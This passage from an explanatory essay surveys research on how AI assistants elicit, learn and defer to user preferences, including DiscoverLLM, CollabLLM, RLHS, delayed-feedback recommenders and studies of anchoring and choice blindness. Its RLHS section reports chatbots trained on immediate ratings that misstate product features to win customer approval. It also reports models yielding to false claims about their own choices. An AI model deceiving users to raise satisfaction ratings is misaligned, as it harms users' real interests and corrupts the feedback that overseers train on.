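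CollabLLM scored below the original Llama on all three tasks. Instructing Llama to help users discover their intents also lowered its scores, while the same instructions raised Qwen's or left them unchanged. Kim and colleagues think this is because Llama mostly asked clarifying questions that the simulated users couldn't answer, whereas Qwen offered concrete options. But the simulator's rules prevent users from answering open questions about intents they haven't discovered, so a model that asks many such questions is bound to do badly. The experiment shows which assistant suits users like these, but not how many real people are like them.

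Kim and colleagues also tested the Llama models with CollabLLM's own simulated users. This test is fairer to models that ask questions, because these users have a complete article in mind from the start. DiscoverLLM's documents still matched the target article best, scoring 0.274 on a measure of overlapping wording that runs from 0 to 1, against 0.239 for the original model and 0.214 for CollabLLM. The test used only 50 articles, but the result suggests that showing options needn't hurt people who already know what they want.

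The best assistant also stopped offering options when it was time to develop one. Kim and colleagues sorted Qwen's turns in creative writing into those that opened up possibilities and those that developed one. In 91% of three-turn stretches, the original model spent all three turns developing a single draft. A version trained only to imitate good conversations had the opposite problem, opening up possibilities in all three turns of 43% of stretches. The version with the highest discovery score had the most even mix of the two kinds of turn.

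The evidence from real people is much weaker. Seventy-five people wrote a story, a poem or a personal essay with one of three versions of Qwen. Of those who used DiscoverLLM, 84% rated the interaction 8 or higher out of 10, compared with 80% for the original model and 72% for the instructed model. If each group had 25 people, DiscoverLLM's lead would be one person over the original model and three over the instructed model, and even a lead of three could easily be chance. One participant said DiscoverLLM "anticipated what I was thinking", but others found its options "overwhelming", and one complained that it removed an idea when asked to adjust it.

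### What the simulator leaves out

Kim and colleagues acknowledge the limitation that they "model discovery rather than construction". The cat was in the tree before the conversation began. Drafts showing dogs and rabbits could lead the user to it sooner or later, but no draft could have made them want a parrot instead. Real users may start with no direction and construct what they want along the way, which, as Kim and colleagues point out, gives the assistant more influence over the result.

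The simulator comes closest to one of the four possible explanations for Ana's request for photographs, the one in which she finds words for a preference she already had. A supporter of the first position could accept every result so far and conclude that drafts are a good way to uncover stable values. Supporters of the second position also want to count wishes that people form while looking at drafts, but DiscoverLLM doesn't test that part of their view.

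The simulator also assumes that users never give up a requirement once they have discovered it. Kim and colleagues checked this against their 75 real conversations and found genuine reversals in only four, such as a user who asked for free verse and then wanted the poem to rhyme. But the sessions averaged about 15 minutes, so they provide little evidence of how often people change their minds after a month, as Ana did.

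### Criticising flats and editing emails

An older method called example-critiquing provides better evidence from real people. The system shows a few options, the person says what is wrong with them, and the system uses the complaint to choose the next ones. Viappiani and colleagues describe the resulting preferences as "volunteered and constructed", because nobody has to answer questions about things they have no view on.

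The system has to remember the complaints. Suppose the student sees a furnished room for 400 Swiss francs and asks for something unfurnished. A system that only looks for something similar to the last option shows her a 600-franc apartment 14 minutes from the university. When she asks for something closer, it shows her an 800-franc apartment, and when she then asks for something cheaper, it goes back to the 600-franc one. A system that keeps a list of what she has said finds the 600-franc studio five minutes away.

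People can also only complain about differences they notice. If every laptop on the screen weighs about three kilograms, a buyer may never think to ask for a lighter one. Viappiani and colleagues therefore add suggestions, which are options that don't best fit the preferences a person has stated so far but would if the person had one more. When the student has mentioned only price, the studio looks worse than the 400-franc room, but seeing the studio may prompt her to say that she wants to live closer or doesn't want furniture.

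They tested this on a real student housing site. Among 63 active users, those who saw suggestions added an average of 1.46 preferences to their initial ones, compared with 0.64 for those who didn't. In a supervised study, 40 students searched both with and without suggestions, then went through all 100 flats and said which one they preferred. Of those who began without suggestions, 45% had found that flat on their first search, and 80% had found it after searching again with suggestions. Of those who began with suggestions, 72% had found it on their first search.

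Comparing the first searches (45% against 72%) removes the effect of practice, but leaves only about 20 people in each group. Students also chose flats that cost about 7% more when they saw suggestions. Viappiani and colleagues take this as a sign of satisfaction, but we'd also expect it if the suggestions had steered the students. The students judged the flats from the listings, without having lived in them.

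People often respond to a draft by editing it themselves. In *Conversations in Space* (Amin, Adatepe and colleagues, 2026), seven of eight heavy users of language models said in interviews that they edit outputs by hand rather than ask for revisions. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that learns from such edits. The system compares its draft with the user's version and has a language model describe a preference that would explain the changes, such as "bullet points". For each new document, it looks up the descriptions from the most similar earlier ones. Over 200 rounds with a simulated user, this reduced the amount of editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with a system that learned nothing.

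Two simpler versions inferred one preference and applied it to every document. For summaries, they led to more editing than a version that learned nothing, probably because the simulated user wanted encyclopedia articles summarized as bullet points but news summarized as a children's story. The system would run the same risk if it applied Ana's request for photographs to her reminder emails.

An edit can also be interpreted in more than one way. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) uses each edit in three ways: as an example to imitate, as evidence that the person prefers the new version to the old, and as a measure of how bad the old version was. Imitating the edited version is risky if the person fixed only the worst part, but they presumably still prefer it to the original. Combining the three worked best overall.

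Leaving a draft alone is even harder to interpret. Amin and colleagues interviewed someone who sometimes gets a result that is 90% right but is "scared to ask for changes" in case the model ruins the rest. Gao and colleagues and Misra and colleagues both say that people may not be aware of all their preferences, but their simulated users, like DiscoverLLM's, have fixed preferences from the start.

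Whichever method it uses, the system has to keep up as people add to their requests and change them. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) turned problems with known answers into conversations in which the user reveals a detail, revises one or switches to a related task. On school maths problems, the accuracy of GPT 5.5, the newest OpenAI model they tested, fell from 99% to 80.5% after two changes of each kind. It was 87.5% after two task switches alone and 97% after two revisions alone. On database questions, restating the user's current request at every turn raised the model's accuracy after task switches from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it reached when given the whole request at once.

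Ana's complaints are mostly revisions, which the models handled well in tests. But the users in those tests followed a script, so none of them changed their mind because of something the assistant showed them.

### When asking is cheaper than showing

CollabLLM did poorly with users who couldn't answer its questions, but it did well with real people. Wu and colleagues observed that RLHF usually rewards each response on its own, so a question scores badly because it doesn't complete the task. They instead simulate a few turns that might follow each response and score the whole conversation for success, length and engagement. A question then scores well if it prevents a bad draft later. In one example, a user wants code that splits a text file into words. An ordinary model assumes the user also wants to remove punctuation and common words, and its final code is still wrong after the user corrects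 it. CollabLLM asks a question before writing the code, and its code is correct.

In a study of 201 people writing documents, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4% compared with the original Llama. Some participants complained that it asked for information they had already given, but one praised it for "making you think of things you never thought of". This suggests that a question can sometimes help people form an answer, a possibility that DiscoverLLM's simulator largely rules out. However, the participants had already answered some short questions about their topic, so they may have had more to say than people who hadn't.

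When people do have answers, the difficulty is choosing the right question. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested models on simulated users who had fixed preferences and answered truthfully. Success ranged from 32% to 98% depending on the task, the topic and the number of preferences. One user wanted restaurants in Mumbai and avoided spicy food. GPT-4o-mini asked about dietary restrictions in its third question, while Qwen2.5-7B asked about regions, local dishes and festivals first and didn't ask about diet until its fifth. The simulated user in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) is likewise told that it knows exactly what it meant. Tests like these can show whether a model would find out Ana's opening hours, but not whether it would find out what feeling she wants the page to give.

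Whether asking or showing drafts is better depends on how likely the person is to have a view already. As a rough example, suppose the system doesn't know whether Ana wants photographs and would guess wrong half the time. She loses ten minutes when it guesses wrong, so she loses five minutes on average if it guesses. Answering a question takes her one minute. If she already has a view, her answer prevents the mistake, and if she doesn't, it is no better than a guess. If q is the chance that she has a view, asking saves 5q − 1 minutes on average compared with guessing. Looking at two drafts takes her three minutes. If she can always choose once she sees them, showing saves two minutes on average, so asking saves more time only if q is above 0.6.

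AI has made drafts much easier to produce, but Ana still has to read them. Answering questions takes effort too. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) distinguishes open, multiple-choice and yes/no questions because they require different amounts of effort from the user. Asking more often isn't necessarily better. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52% of its sessions on office tasks and succeeded in 3%, while Claude asked far less often and succeeded in 11%. Other differences between the models could explain that gap.

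Asking first also makes sense when a wrong guess would be hard to undo. Under OpenAI's rules for its models, which *SpecEval* (2025) reproduces, the assistant should attempt most requests and mention what further information would help. The exceptions include cases where a wrong assumption would do too much harm, such as making a bank transfer or sending an ex a message meant for a spouse. Even then, the assistant could safely show a draft of the message without sending it.

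A draft can show only part of the product. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) proposes that an AI system should choose a draft that addresses what it is unsure about, such as an outline to settle the scope of a document or one finished paragraph to settle its tone. For Ana, the system could make one staff profile with a photograph and see what she says before it designs the rest of the page.

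## The third position: defer to reactions after the outcome

After a month, Ana knows things about her booking page that she couldn't have learned from a draft. Patients keep ringing the clinic because they can't find the next free appointment, and on a small phone the staff photographs push the calendar off the screen. Supporters of the third position would give the most weight to her verdict at this point.

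Part of their case is that she now knows more. A good designer might have predicted the phone calls, but nobody could have told her in advance what running her clinic with this page would be like, or whether she would still like the photographs after seeing them two hundred times.

The other part is that the decision belongs to Ana, because it is her clinic and she has to live with the page. A supporter of the first position could treat her verdict as good evidence of her stable values and still overrule it if other evidence suggested otherwise. Under the third position, her verdict is normally final, so nobody has to work out which of her earlier answers were mistakes.

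### Approving an action and judging what comes of it

Paul Christiano's proposal for approval-directed agents is an early statement of deference in AI. Most designs for a powerful AI system give it a goal and have it choose actions that serve that goal. Christiano's imaginary agent, Arthur, instead estimates how highly his overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate. In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, the agent chooses the action a that maximises V(a), where V(a) is how good the operator would consider a "upon reflection".

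With this design, nobody has to write down Hugh's values in advance, and questions that nobody foresaw can wait until they come up. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur will probably do mediocre work, which is less dangerous than competently pursuing the wrong goal. But Arthur can't do much better than Hugh's judgment allows. In chess, he would play the moves that look good to Hugh, even if he could find stronger ones.

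Hugh, however, rates the action rather than its consequences. Ana could think about a page for several hours without realising that her patients would miss the next free appointment. RLHF usually collects an even hastier judgment, approval of an output on sight. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) uses the term "alignment myopia" for this reliance on immediate preferences with too little attention to later consequences. Supporters of the third position want Ana's judgment of the consequences, which can differ from her first impression and from her considered opinion of the design.

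### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, built a training method on this difference, called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. They start with the person's utility, which is the total reward the person gets after the conversation with an AI system ends at time k:

U = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ; θ), summed from t = k to t = k + N.

Here sₜ is the state of the world at time t, aₜ is what the person does, and r is the reward they get from it. θ stands for the person's preferences. γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and N is how far ahead the sum runs.

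When the conversation ends, the person doesn't know exactly what state the world is in. A shopper, for example, may not know whether a television really has the screen it is supposed to have. Let EU(s, z; θ) be the utility someone can expect if the world is in state s and they act on z, which is everything in their head after the conversation. Liang and colleagues then define two values:

foresight value = the average of EU(s, z; θ), with s drawn from the person's own beliefs, b(s | z)

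hindsight value = the average of EU(s, z; θ), with s drawn from a separate model of the world, P(s | w)

where w is the information that the world model has. An assistant can raise the foresight value by helping the person choose better, but also by making them more optimistic, because b depends on z and the conversation shapes z. In the hindsight value, z still affects what the person decides to do, but it has no effect on how that decision turns out.

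Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three in the shop has it. Liang and colleagues give a purchase a utility of −1 if it doesn't meet the customer's requirement, and buying nothing a utility of 0. If the purchase meets the requirement, its utility is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best possible purchase scores 1. An honest chatbot says no television qualifies, and the customer leaves with 0. A dishonest one says two of them do, and the customer buys the cheaper one, expecting a utility of 1. If the customer rates the conversation right after buying, the dishonest chatbot will probably get the higher rating. When the customer finds out that the television isn't 8K, the utility turns out to be −1, which is worse than the 0 from the honest answer.

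Training on real outcomes would mean waiting for customers to use their purchases, and some of them would suffer from bad advice in the meantime. Liang and colleagues therefore have a language model simulate the outcome and show it to the judge before the judge gives any feedback. The simulator must not be given the conversation. If its input included the false claim that the television was 8K, it might predict a happy owner, and training would again reward lying. With this restriction, the simulator can make mistakes without giving the assistant a reason to mislead anyone about the outcome. The assistant might still learn to steer customers towards products that the simulator overrates.

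A verdict also depends on how much of the outcome the person has seen. Liang and colleagues prove that as people see more of the outcome, their comparisons get arbitrarily close to the ones they would make after seeing all of it, provided they make only random errors in judging what they have seen. Suppose Ana's booking page is worth between 0 and 1 to her each month, and each month counts 10% less than the one before. After one month, 90% of the possible value is still ahead, and after a year, 28% is. These figures are the worst case, because one month with a booking page is usually a good guide to the next.

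### Experiments with shopping, restaurants and courses

Liang and colleagues tested the method on chatbots that advise people about purchases, restaurants and online courses. In each conversation the customer chooses among three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot has the full list of features, but the customer has to ask about them. A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and picked which of two chatbots had given better service. For ordinary RLHF, it picked without any information about how its purchases had turned out, while for RLHS it was first told whether what it bought met its requirement. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 such comparisons for each setting and used them to train two models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, both small and old by late 2026.

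Under ordinary RLHF, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell. By the end, the Llama-2 shopping assistant had an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average utility of −0.71, which is worse than if its customers had bought nothing. With RLHS, satisfaction was lower (0.41) but utility was higher (0.18). When the small model simulated the outcomes itself, it was less accurate than the large one, but utility still reached 0.12. RLHF also raised satisfaction and lowered utility in the restaurant and course settings.

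One conversation shows how this happens. The customer needs an 8K television and would like the cheapest one that qualifies.

| Choice | Price | Listed resolution | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television A | $1,860 | 8K | 1,438 / 1,860 = 0.77 |
| Television B | $1,010 | Not specified | −1 |
| Television C | $1,438 | 8K | 1,438 / 1,438 = 1 |
| Buy nothing | – | – | 0 |

(B gets −1 because an unspecified resolution counts as failing the requirement.) The chatbot trained on immediate ratings correctly says that A and C are 8K, but then recommends B as the cheapest 8K television, and the customer buys it. The chatbot trained with RLHS recommends C. At the end of the conversation, the first customer thinks they have found an 8K television for $428 less than the second customer paid, so we expect the first customer to be at least as satisfied as the second.

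In the human study, Liang and colleagues tested two versions of a Llama-3-8B chatbot on 200 people, 100 for each version. They told each participant what feature the product had to have. Participants asked the chatbot about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it. The researchers used these choices to calculate the regret rate.

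| Average result | RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots were almost equally popular until people learned what they had bought. Immediate ratings of the RLHS chatbot correlated with utility, but those of the RLHF chatbot showed no significant correlation. So immediate ratings can be informative when the advice is honest, but not once a system has learned in training to raise them by other means.

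The effects also extended beyond shopping. On one set of tests for made-up information, Llama-3-8B scored 0.44 before either kind of training, 0.43 after RLHF on shopping conversations and 0.50 after RLHS on the same conversations. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) studied the RLHF versions of these models and found further evidence that the RLHF training makes models more indifferent to the truth.

RLHS did not always make the chatbot fully honest. In one conversation, the customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, one at $950 and one at $770, but the chatbot said the $950 one was the only suitable option. The customer bought it, which gave a utility of 770/950, or 0.81. The simulated customer learned only about its own purchase, so it would not have found out about the cheaper model from the outcome. Liang and colleagues also tried a version that reveals the facts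 about every option, which is possible in a simulation but rarely in real life.

Ana has the same problem, because she has lived with only one page. She may never find out if a different page would have halved the phone calls. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) defines regret as the loss from choosing an option that turns out worse than one passed up. By that definition, the dishwasher buyer lost $180, but would feel no regret without learning about the other model.

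### What RLHS holds fixed

Liang and colleagues use the same preferences, θ, to define both foresight value and hindsight value. The two differ only in where the beliefs about the world come from, so RLHS corrects people's predictions but not their preferences. The human study also held preferences fixed. Participants received their requirement at the start and later learned whether the product met it, all in about five minutes. The study therefore didn't test whether preferences change with use, such as whether someone who wanted an 8K television would still care about resolution after watching it for a month.

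RLHS therefore supports deferring to Ana's later reaction when she lacked facts at first. She always wanted patients to book easily and thought this page would let them, but she learned from the phone calls that it didn't. A system will serve her better if it learns from her correction rather than from her satisfaction on launch day.

But suppose Ana had no view about photographs at first and came to care about them because patients kept mentioning them. The page with photographs might be worth 0.2 to her under her preferences on the first day, θ₀, and 0.8 under her preferences a month later, θ₁. The definitions include only one θ, so they don't determine which value to use. A supporter of the third position would choose θ₁, but needs a separate argument for that choice and has to address the risk that a system scored by θ₁ will try to change what Ana wants.

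Another difficulty is that these reactions are hard to simulate. It is easy to simulate whether a television has 8K resolution, because the answer is in a table. To simulate Ana's verdict after a month, a language model would have to forecast how she will feel about the page, and part of the reason for deferring to her was that this couldn't be forecast. If the system trained on the forecast, it would learn from the model's prediction instead of Ana's reaction. When preferences form only through experience, someone has to collect the real reactions.

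### Collecting reactions after the fact

People do revise their opinions of real AI answers. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that prompts people to rate a chatbot conversation when it ends and again when a related email arrives, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel. Over two weeks, eight people rated 71 conversations twice, about 44 hours apart on average. Trust ratings changed for 40 conversations, falling for 32 and rising for 8. Relevance ratings changed for 54, falling for 36 and rising for 18.

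The drop in trust was the only statistically significant change among the five qualities tested, and it barely reached significance (p = 0.045), so it could be chance. Most of the conversations were about homework, and a matching email doesn't prove that anyone acted on the advice. The interviews show more about why people change their minds. One participant, entirely confident in ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy, told colleagues about it and learned from one of them that the policy no longer existed. Another followed a recipe and found that it made less food than expected. Both had learned facts, which RLHS handles well. Gebreegziabher and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the overall change came from better judgment and how much from hindsight bias, one of several errors that can distort a later reaction.

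Some people never realize they were mistaken, even after seeing the outcome. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, for ones that might give users false beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases. In a separate set of user feedback, conversations with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than usual. In about 50 cases, people had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written or coached them on, and many soon regretted it, with comments like "it wasn't me". A system that learned from those reactions would get information missing from the thumbs-up ratings. But in about 50 other cases, people had adopted elaborate false beliefs and often acted on them, with serious losses. Most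 of them still held those beliefs, so deferring to their later reactions would reinforce the mistake.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want companies to offer at least one optional mode trained for users' long-term well-being. They accept immediate preferences as a training target for tasks such as coding and summarising, but are concerned about personal advice. Suppose someone keeps asking an assistant about a love interest who sends mixed signals, and the assistant keeps saying that the person is probably just busy. Each answer is reasonable and welcome, but over several weeks the reassurance can keep the user from facing the truth, and no rating of a single answer would show this.

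Anderson and colleagues describe three training signals, each requiring more resources than the last. The first is a score for single answers, based on features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty. The second comes from a model trained to predict the outcome from part of a conversation. The third comes from comparing whole conversations by their results, for example by asking people days or weeks later how much they regret what they did. This third signal is closest to the third position, but it doesn't show which part of the advice was responsible. If Ana is unhappy after a month, the cause could be the photographs, the calendar or a new receptionist.

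Critics worry that these follow-ups would be noisy and intrusive, and that a system trained on them would start telling people what is good for them. Anderson and colleagues reply that people should choose the mode themselves, share as little data as possible, and be able to overrule the assistant whenever it pushes back. They concede that defaults and labels could still steer people.

It may also be hard to get enough reactions. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a video service where fewer than 2% of viewers answer a one-question survey placed directly below the video. A survey a month later would probably get even fewer responses. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) points out that people may wait a long time to learn whether financial, dietary or career advice was good,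 and that some historical, personal and political questions never get a clear answer. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) suggests learning from actions such as returning an item or cancelling a booking, which requires no survey. Whether that would work over long periods is unknown.

Recommender systems already learn from delayed behaviour on a very large scale. Spotify ranks podcasts that a listener hasn't tried by multiplying the chance that they will start the show by the number of days they would then be likely to play it over the next 60. A show that 10% of people start and then play on two days scores 0.2. One that 4% start and then play on 15 days scores 0.6, so it ranks higher. But a new show doesn't have 60 days of data yet. In *Impatient Bandits*, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) use older shows to learn how the first days of listening relate to the full 60, then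 update their estimate for each new show as the days pass.

In simulations based on real listening records, a method that judged shows by whether people came back the next day kept making poor choices. A method that waited for complete results did about as badly for the first 60 days. A third method, which updated daily, did almost as well as a hypothetical one that could see all 60 days at once. Spotify then compared daily updating with waiting in a two-month test involving hundreds of millions of users. With daily updating, each recommendation of a recently released show led to over 50% more listening in the following 60 days. Across all shows on the shelf the gain was over 10%, although slightly fewer people tried a new show.

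This removes much of the drawback of waiting, at least for a company with millions of users and outcomes that early behaviour predicts well. But Zhang and colleagues measured how long people listened and did not ask them whether they were glad they had. By the same measure, Ana's page would do well if patients kept using it, even if they had no other way to book.

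## Whether a stable preference lies beneath unstable answers

Suppose one copy of Ana sees a plain booking page first and asks for photographs, while another sees a crowded page first and asks for something plainer. If Ana has a stable preference about booking pages, both copies should want much the same page once they have seen the alternatives and used them for a while. If she forms a preference from whatever is in front of her, the two may never agree, even if each gives consistent answers about the page she ended up with.

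Researchers can run this test on groups, though not on one person, by randomly giving the groups different starting points and checking whether their answers converge. If the first position is right, the answers should converge, at least on things people care about. Many studies instead check whether one person's answers agree with each other. This is easier to test but can't settle the question alone, because people can be consistent about a preference that began by accident.

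### Prices that start from an arbitrary number

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, a book and two bottles of wine. The students said whether they would buy each one at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then gave the most they would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16.

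Yet the students were consistent in how they ranked the products. More than 95% valued the keyboard above a trackball and the highly rated wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues explain this by supposing that people start with a range of acceptable prices, perhaps $5 to $30 for the ordinary wine and $10 to $50 for the better one. A student whose number is 25 can't tell from what she already knows whether to pay $25 for the ordinary bottle. But once she says yes, the better bottle must be worth more than $25 to her, and her later prices follow from that. Anyone who saw only the later prices would think her values were already settled.

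Experience of what they are pricing may not be enough to give people a stable price. Ariely and colleagues tested this by playing 132 people an unpleasant 30-second tone, then asking some whether they would hear it again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. Over nine rounds, everyone then named the smallest payment they would accept for tones of different lengths. The 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group for 60 cents. Both groups sensibly wanted more for longer tones, but their prices didn't move closer together over the nine rounds. The 50-cent group asked for too much to be paid in many rounds and earned $1.53 on average, compared with $2.16 for the 10-cent group.

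Competition didn't remove the effect of the starting amount either. In another experiment, 53 students in small groups bid against each other to be paid for listening to the tones. Some groups had first been asked a question about 10 cents and others one about $1. Bids within each group drew closer together, but the average payment for a tone was 8 cents in the 10-cent groups and 59 cents in the $1 groups.

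This is close to the test with two Anas, and it counts against the idea that people have a stable price for an unpleasant noise. They may still have a stable dislike of it. In a third experiment, 90 students priced longer tones after considering an amount taken from their social security number. Those with high numbers asked for $5.76 on average, and those with low numbers asked for $3.55. The students then ranked the tone among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk, and their numbers had no detectable effect on where they placed it. So the students may have disliked the tone consistently without having a consistent way to put a price on that dislike.

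A supporter of the first position could accept that, but would find a later paper harder to accept. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec's *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value* presents three studies in which some people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after trying a sample of it.

The original results were also unusually strong. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) compares them with later attempts. A Swedish study of 116 students found the anchoring effect for five of six products, but an American study of 78 students found it for none, and another team failed to reproduce the results for unpleasant experiences. Yoon and colleagues ran their own studies and found clear effects, near the middle of the earlier range. They suspected that the failures came from computer-generated numbers or from testing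 in a laboratory instead of a classroom, but neither explained the difference. The effect was larger when the gap between the high and low starting numbers covered more of the range of prices that people would plausibly pay, which fits Ariely and colleagues' explanation.

Meta-analyses give similar results. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) combined 53 studies of prices because later results had been weaker and less consistent than the strong early ones. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which covers numerical judgments in general, found that people given high starting numbers answered about 0.8 standard deviations higher than people given low ones, and the effect remained large after correction for publication bias. But many of those judgments are estimates of facts, such as the length of a river, where there is no preference to construct. For prices, the effect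 is probably real but smaller than the keyboard result suggests.

### Choices that people don't recognise

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of two faces, secretly swapped the photographs, and then asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps as they happened. In the other cases they often gave detailed and confident reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

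Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same trick with AI training data. Fifty online workers each read 20 pairs of AI answers and chose the better one. For four of the pairs, Wu used the next page to show them the answer they had rejected, tell them they had chosen it, and ask why it was better. The workers failed to report 91% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 workers reported none. One worker had chosen an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. The worker was then shown a worse answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, and praised it as "specific and accurate".

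The 91% figure depends on a strict definition of noticing, which required the worker to write that this wasn't the answer they had selected. Complaining that the answer was poor didn't count. About 40% of the workers showed some awareness of the trick, and nine of them described it in a questionnaire afterwards although they had reported no swaps. Some people who reported nothing gave reasons that fitted their original choice better than the answer on the screen, so they had kept some memory of that choice. Wu also cites a study of pupil size in which people seemed to detect swaps they never mentioned.

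Someone who fails to notice a swap may still have a stable preference. These workers were comparing unfamiliar texts for a modest payment, and had little reason to remember which one they had picked or to dispute what the website showed them. A person can forget a choice and make the same one again the next day. They can also see merits in an answer they rejected, particularly when the two were close. To find out whether the preference was stable, someone would have to show people the same pair again later, without a swap.

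The experiment is much better evidence against trusting people's explanations. In an older study, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to choose the best of four pairs of stockings, and people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. All four pairs were identical, but people explained their choices by describing differences in quality, and nobody mentioned position. If Ana says she wants photographs because they look "professional", an AI system should be careful about applying that explanation to her other pages.

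People also seem more likely to notice changes to their answers on subjects that matter to them. When Hall and colleagues reversed people's answers to moral and political questions, people noticed between a third and a half of the changes. The experiments differ in other ways, so the difference in detection may have other causes, but it is what we would expect if people have firmer views about morality than about strangers' faces. Swaps can also change what people choose afterwards, which is a separate problem from failing to notice them.

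Replacing human raters with language models doesn't remove the difficulty. Wu calmly told 15 models, all now outdated, that they had picked the answer they had rejected. Nine of them almost always objected, but they could reread their own reasons. When Wu removed those reasons from the conversation, the share of false statements DeepSeek-R1 accepted rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. When the experimenter openly disagreed with their real choice, the typical model gave in 91% of the time.

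### How much damage wrong labels do

These results don't mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because the human experiment swapped people's choices after they had made them, and ordinary rating websites don't do that. To measure the effect of wrong labels separately, Wu reversed a random share of the labels in a dataset of 160,800 comparisons and trained reward models on the result. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers fell by half when 16.3% of the labels were reversed for a small model, and 32.6% for a larger one.

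The models could still usually tell which answer people preferred. With 10% of the labels reversed, the small model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The Bradley–Terry model explains why. Suppose raters prefer one answer to another 90% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 2.20 between the scores. If we reverse 16.3% of the labels at random, the better answer wins

0.9 × 0.837 + 0.1 × 0.163 = 77% of the time,

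which corresponds to a gap of 1.21. The gap is little more than half as large, but the better answer is still ahead. Random errors shrink all the gaps without changing the order, unless half the labels are wrong.

Errors from constructed preferences may not be random, though. If a question's wording pushes most raters the same way, it can change how the answers rank, and collecting more labels won't help. Errors may also cluster in close comparisons. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels where the two answers were closest, the reward signal almost disappeared, whereas reversing the 30% with the clearest differences left it largely intact. Reversing every close label is harsher than real indecision, because a rater with no preference would pick each answer about half the time. Still, the result suggests that developers should worry most about the comparisons that raters find difficult.

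We don't know how many labels in real datasets are wrong in this sense. Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, not much better than chance. But two people with firm preferences can also disagree, so low agreement is weak evidence about whether either would change their own answer.

### Preferences that shift for a decision and then return

People may also adjust what they care about to make a difficult choice easier. In *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction* (2004), Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak asked 80 students to rate features of a job, such as a private office or a long commute, before they knew of any offers. The students then chose between two imaginary jobs. One had a short commute and a private office. The other had a cubicle and a longer commute, but paid $1,400 more and gave more holiday.

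To push students towards one of the jobs, the researchers put it in a lively part of town and the other in a dull industrial area. Most students chose the job in the lively area, and the push also changed how they rated features unrelated to location. Students who chose the job with the private office thought having one mattered more than they had before, and those who chose the other job thought it mattered less.

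In a second experiment, the researchers removed the difference in location and told students to put off their decision because one of the companies might be sold. Students leaning towards the better-paid job had already shifted their ratings to favour it, but the shift among the others wasn't statistically significant at that stage. So at least some people change their ratings before they decide, not only afterwards to justify the decision.

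These changes usually don't last. Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, repeated the job choice with 28 students and brought them back a week later. On a scale from −5 to 5, the students favoured the features of the job they chose by about 0.4 points beforehand, 0.95 when they decided, and 0.1 a week later. The final figure wasn't significantly different from the first. In a second experiment, 82 students made two such choices. In three of the four groups of choosers, the ratings returned to their starting level within 10 to 15 minutes. The shifts had strengthened existing preferences but hadn't reversed them.

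This is some of the best evidence for the first position. If people's ratings move during a decision and then move back, they must have something fairly steady to return to. The evidence also suggests that the moment of decision is a bad time to ask someone how much they care about something. An AI system that asked Ana about photographs just after she had chosen a page full of them would probably overestimate how much they matter to her.

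Still, these jobs were imaginary, and nobody had to make the commute. Simon and colleagues expect longer-lasting changes when the features are new to someone, or when the person keeps coming back to the decision. Both are true of Ana, who has never commissioned a booking page before and will see this one every working day. The sessions in the tone experiments took only about 25 minutes, so they don't show how long such effects last either.

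### What experience does to preferences

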